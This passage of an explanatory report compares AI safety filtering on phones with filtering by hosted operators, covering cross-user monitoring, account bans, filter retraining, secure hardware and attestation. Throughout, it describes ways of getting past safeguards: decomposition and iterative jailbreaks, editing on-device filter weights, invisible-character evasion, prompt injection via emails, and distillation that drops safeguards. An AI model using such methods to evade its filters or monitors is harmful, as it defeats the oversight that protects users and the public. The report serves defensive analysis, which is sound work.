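Using this server does not give Apple the monitoring that Microsoft has. Apple says Private Cloud Compute never stores prompts, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy protections. The design provides more computing power and memory for each request, but it deliberately leaves Apple unable to review past requests.

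The phone's own filter may still check requests that go to the server. In the thread *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, a developer describes an app that sent photos to the server model from a test version of iOS 27. Requests began to fail after 12 to 18 photos, and according to the logs, a text-safety component had reached a usage limit. A reply suggested that the limit might come from how iOS restricts background tasks. Based on the logs, the safety check appears to have run on the phone, but Apple has not confirmed this.

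If so, the phone would filter the message and the server would answer it, which is almost the reverse of a cascade with its second filter on a server. Harmless requests to the server model can fail too. One developer reported that it often returned guardrail errors when asked to analyse songs, and that identical requests gave different results.

Apple has also opened the framework to other models. Anthropic and Google are publishing packages for their server models, and developers can run open models locally. The guardrail setting in developers' code belongs to Apple's on-device model, so Apple's guardrails may not apply to models that replace it. Server providers can apply their own filters to requests, but a local model may have no filter.

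Google's hybrid system also lets developers send complex requests to a server. With Firebase AI Logic, an app can use Gemini Nano when it is available and switch to the larger Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro in the cloud when it isn't. Google suggests keeping sensitive instructions on the server and checking that cloud requests come from the genuine app. Both companies' designs send a request to the server because it is difficult or the phone can't run the model, not because a filter flagged it as suspicious.

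### Which devices are left out

Not every phone has the memory or processor to run these models. SecurityWeek reports an RSAC estimate that consumers had at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence in December 2025. Older iPhones can't use the on-device model, and Apple restricts its server model to devices that support Apple Intelligence, so an app on an unsupported iPhone has to do without the feature or use another provider's model. Apple Watches gained access to the framework in 2026 through the server model.

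In June 2026, Apple introduced an updated 3-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter model that runs only on its most capable hardware. Loading all of the larger model would take 5 GB of memory even at 2 bits per weight, so the phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts it needs for a particular prompt, using between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. It can occasionally change which parts are loaded while writing, but flash storage is too slow to do this for every token.

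The same technique might make a large guard model more practical on a phone. Apple says it uses separate guardrail models for different languages, which could also reduce how much the phone has to load at once. Apple has published comparisons of the new models' answers with their predecessors', but no detection or false positive rates for the guardrails.

Apple also offers its server model without cloud charges only to developers in its Small Business Program whose apps have had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. Developers of more popular apps can still use the on-device model and its guardrails, but may have to pay another company for a larger model.

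Google's approach works better for people with cheaper phones, provided the developer sets up the cloud fallback and the phone has a connection. A phone that can't run Gemini Nano then gets its answers from a larger model in a data centre, where Google can run filters too large for the phone. The owner gives up the privacy of local processing, and the app doesn't work offline.

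## What a central operator can do that a filter on the phone cannot

A filter on a phone can check only what passes through that phone. A company that hosts a model can also compare messages from many users, close accounts, change its filter for everyone at once, and run that filter on machines its users don't control. Faster phone chips would not replace any of these functions.

How much it matters to lose the central operator's capabilities depends on whether the phone's owner wants the filter's protection or wants an answer the filter is meant to block.

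### Seeing patterns across many users

Most guard models look for messages that are harmful by themselves. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this harm from harm that is apparent only across several messages. In a decomposition attack, for example, the attacker splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. *Magnet* (2026) compared sending the whole goal in one message, spreading the parts over one conversation, and giving each part to a new agent that had not seen the others. Models refused least often when the parts went to separate agents, although for some models splitting the goal did not make the attack much more successful.

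A network of dating apps shows what a company can find by looking across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had been told that everyone on the service was human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and according to Anthropic no individual exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A filter on a single phone would have had only those exchanges to examine.

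A hosting company's view is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company's investigation of a group in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models for different parts of their work, as the dating studio did.

Software that looks for these patterns can miss them too. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that searched many separate conversations for clusters of harmful requests. It caught some misuse, but decomposition attacks often got past it. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) considers an attacker who keeps rewording the text in front of a harmful question until the filter misses it. A filter that judges each query alone cannot connect the attempts.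 A clustering defence groups similar queries and has a second language model read each group, but according to the paper's title, this does not prevent the attack.

A phone could do a little of this monitoring by keeping a history of its owner's requests and checking them together, which might catch a decomposition attack spread over several days. Google's AICore keeps no such history, which protects privacy but means that an app would have to keep the records itself. No phone could detect a scam spread over thousands of other devices without receiving data about them.

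### What monitoring costs in privacy

To find patterns, a company has to keep people's messages and sometimes read them. Anthropic's investigation of Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, shows how much a company may learn this way. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, sent requests containing internal code and working passwords or keys from several firms, and had no way of knowing that Anthropic was receiving them.

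Anthropic argues that it can't safely offer advanced help with biology unless it retains some data and checks who its users are. In one of its own cases, a group hid its requests by sending them through a service with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the content is not kept. A hosted service that keeps no records therefore loses much of the monitoring that a phone also lacks.

In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) propose a compromise for groups of managed devices, such as a company's phones. Each device would report the type of event, the software version and a coded recipient, but no messages or screenshots. Analysts could then compare two software versions for unexpected changes. The reports would leave out groups so small that someone in them might be identified.

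A phone maker could adapt Chung and Badhe's scheme to count how often its filter blocks something. A sudden rise might reveal a new attack, but the count wouldn't show the attack's wording or include attacks the filter missed. Chung and Badhe have not collected any events from devices, so nobody knows how well their scheme detects problems. An owner who controls the phone could also make it send false counts.

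### Closing accounts

Companies that host AI models regularly close accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia.

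Bans often work only for a while. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, but the traffic moved to a second pool.

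The biology case still shows why it helps to have people investigate what a filter blocks. One blocked request led Anthropic to discover the whole platform and warn other AI companies and government authorities. A filter on a phone would only have refused the request.

People don't need an account to run a model already on their phone, and closing an account wouldn't delete the model. Apple and Google have some power over app developers because they can remove apps from their stores. Anthropic gave both companies the publisher details of the dating apps, but the studio behind them had built them to show a different interface during store review. Removing apps also does nothing about a phone owner who asks harmful questions in an app that everyone else uses properly.

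### Updating a filter after a new attack

A company can retrain a filter quickly if it knows about an attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR and Crescendo:

1. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind.
2. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
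3. They fine-tuned an input classifier, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and on harmless messages.

Retraining the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as Crescendo with each message in code, the factor was more than 15. The retrained filter blocked harmless messages only slightly more often.

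Peng and colleagues also had a language model write search patterns that matched the attacks. Using one example of each kind of attack, these patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold, but they worked less well on altered versions. A phone could store and run such patterns with very little memory or computation, so they might serve as a stopgap until a retrained classifier is ready.

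A system in commercial use works on a similar principle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then produce about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system adjusts the mix to correct the current guard's mistakes. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The older manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

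At 4 bits per weight, that guard would occupy 0.85 GB, which some phones could hold. Whether a phone maker could copy the method depends on how it would learn about new threats. Sangfor's staff find new jailbreak techniques through customer feedback, internal testing, research papers and security forums, all of which a phone maker can use too. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that updates its knowledge weekly or monthly, partly by searching for new research and public collections of jailbreaks.

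Harmful subjects that the guard has never encountered are harder to find this way, because people may ask about them in ordinary language. For these, Sangfor's system scores the conversations it processes:

novelty = average distance in meaning from the 10 closest training examples

One server-side defence groups the most unusual conversations and sends any group of 30 or more to staff. This requires the text of real conversations, which phones don't send if they keep requests private. However, Sangfor's customers report many gaps in its defences themselves, and Apple already asks app developers to report false alarms.

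Phones can receive a new filter without waiting for a new operating system. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* describes two ways that Apple delivers models separately from system updates, and Google updates Gemini Nano through AICore. Larger filters require much more data transfer. Sending a 15-million-parameter classifier to 200 million phones would transfer about 1.5 million gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, while sending Sangfor's guard would transfer 170 million gigabytes.

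A server can switch everyone to the new filter at once, but a phone that is offline or short of storage keeps the old one. An owner who is willing to update usually has weaker protection until the new filter is installed. An owner who wants to use the attack can refuse the update and keep the weakness for as long as the phone works. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that each update needs testing, and a phone maker has to test it on more than one chip and model version.

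### Keeping the filter out of the attacker's hands

The operator of the covert biology platform could not remove Claude's filter, so it sent the requests that Claude would refuse to another company's model. A researcher working on bird flu instead used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which had fewer safeguards. Neither user could control the filter on the server, and both looked for a model without one.

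A phone's owner may be able to change the filter itself. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, published in November 2026, examined the small models that Apple's systems use for jobs such as sorting text messages. The researchers used a virtual iPhone with the operating system's restrictions removed. By making tiny changes to the weights of two models, they reversed nearly all of those models' test results, and they observed no check on the weights when the phone loaded or ran them.

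An ordinary iPhone does protect against this. Apple seals the part of storage that holds the system's files, and the phone verifies the seal when it starts. Malicious software on a standard phone can't rewrite sealed models, even with full administrator rights. The *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* researchers had to defeat the seal first, and restarting the device undid their changes. Making the changes permanent would require control of the start-up process. The researchers suggest that checking each file as it loads would have caught every edit with little overhead. They did not examine Apple's language model or its guardrails, which may have other protections.

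For an owner who wants the filter to work, a remote attacker's words are usually a more immediate threat than altered files. Chung and Badhe list emails, web pages, calendar entries and screenshots among the places where someone could plant instructions for an assistant. The attacker needs no access to the phone's files, so the filter's accuracy matters most. One of Apple's text-message filters changed its classification of 13 out of 20 messages when researchers inserted invisible characters. A filter on a server could make the same mistakes, although its operator might notice one hostile message reaching many people.

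A phone owner who wants forbidden answers can study the filter as well as change it. Someone attacking a hosted filter may learn only whether it blocked each attempt, and each attempt may leave a record. With a copy of the filter's weights, an attacker can read its exact score, calculate which changes would lower that score, and try as many prompts as they like without anyone noticing. The researchers could read weights in about a third of the Apple model files in the analysis without decrypting anything.

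Most owners wouldn't need to get around the phone maker's filter, because they can install an open model with no filter, and many small models answer harmful questions without a jailbreak. Protecting the filter from the phone's owner therefore prevents harm only if the phone maker's model gives more useful answers to harmful questions than the unfiltered models that run on the same phone.

### Secure hardware

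TrustZone, the isolated area of a phone's chip, could make a filter much harder to remove. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use it in *TZ-LLM* to keep a model's weights secret from possible attackers, including a curious owner. The phone stores the weights encrypted, and only the program inside TrustZone can decrypt and run them.

That secrecy could also help enforce a filter. Suppose the same protected program contained both the model and the filter, and released a reply only after the filter approved it. An owner who deleted the program to remove the filter would also lose the model. Putting only the filter in TrustZone would achieve much less, because the owner could change the software outside TrustZone to ignore the filter's result. Neither *TZ-LLM* nor *FlexServe* tests this use.

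The measured slowdown is fairly small. TZ-LLM starts computing with the first parts of the model while it loads and decrypts the rest. In tests with models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, the wait for the first token was 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than in an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage. Text generation was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. But compared with an unprotected phone that keeps the whole model in memory, TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to start, although with 512-token prompts the difference was only 13% to 19%.

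*FlexServe* reports that its protected models generated text about 3% more slowly than unprotected ones, and that ordinary programs kept 97.2% of their usual performance. Both teams used development boards with 16 GB of memory, so phones with less might slow down more.

Neither system defends against physical attacks, or against attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. This gap is larger when the attacker is the phone's owner, who has the device in hand and plenty of time. If one person extracted the weights and published them, everyone else could run the model without its filter. Encryption would not stop anyone from running an unfiltered copy of an open model, because its weights are already public.

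Secure hardware gives an owner who wants the filter some protection against malware that tries to alter it. But *FlexServe* acknowledges that if malware takes over the operating system, it can still change what an ordinary app sends to the protected model and what the app shows the user.

### Proving that a phone is unaltered

With attestation, a phone's secure hardware signs a statement about the software the phone is running, and someone else checks the signature. *FlexServe* also signs each reply, along with a code calculated from the request, so another device can confirm that the reply came from the protected model. The phone's own app can check the signature too, but someone who controls the operating system can make the app skip the check.

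Attestation works best when the party checking it has something to withhold. Google lets developers require it before an app can use a cloud model. A phone maker could likewise refuse to send new models to phones that fail the check. However, a phone that already has a model and never goes online can run it without passing the check.

A phone could prove that its filter was intact even if the filter missed most jailbreaks. Chung and Badhe make a similar point about privacy in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where attestation can show which software is running but not that it uses people's data appropriately.

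### Private cloud processing

A phone maker can also move difficult requests, and the filter that checks them, to a private cloud. The phone's owner then can't alter the filter, and the phone maker can update it for everyone at once.

Private processing still doesn't let the operator monitor activity across users, because Apple designed its system not to keep requests. In longer conversations, the servers may store encrypted computations between turns, but according to Chung and Badhe, the servers can't read them without keys from the user's device. A filter could therefore check a whole conversation while it was under way, but investigators couldn't review it afterwards.

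Users also have to trust the design to some extent. Apple publishes technical details and lets researchers inspect the software, but Chung and Badhe note that the completed independent examination covered how Apple sets up the servers, not how the AI service behaves.

### Do weaker models need less protection?

Phone models know less than the large models in data centres, so they may not need defences as strong against weapons projects. Anthropic provides some evidence for this, though only about its own hosted models. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave the researcher working on bird flu mainly clerical help, and much less of an advantage than its stronger models would have. Most phone models are weaker than either of those two.

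The argument is much weaker for harms that require little expertise. A romance scam depends on friendly conversation, and the dating studio already used a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers. At ten seconds per message, about 20 phones running continuously could have written all 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The messages might have been less convincing than Claude's, but no company could have seen the pattern or closed an account.

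A model with little knowledge can still cause harm if it can act on its owner's behalf. An assistant that follows instructions in a malicious email could send money or private files to a stranger. A weaker model may need more protection against such attacks than a stronger one if it is easier to fool.

Small models can also gain abilities from larger ones through distillation. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people develop dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the training conversations contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and it doesn't say how far the finding applies to models small enough for a phone. But Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between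 May and July 2026, and Alibaba also publishes small Qwen models that run on phones.
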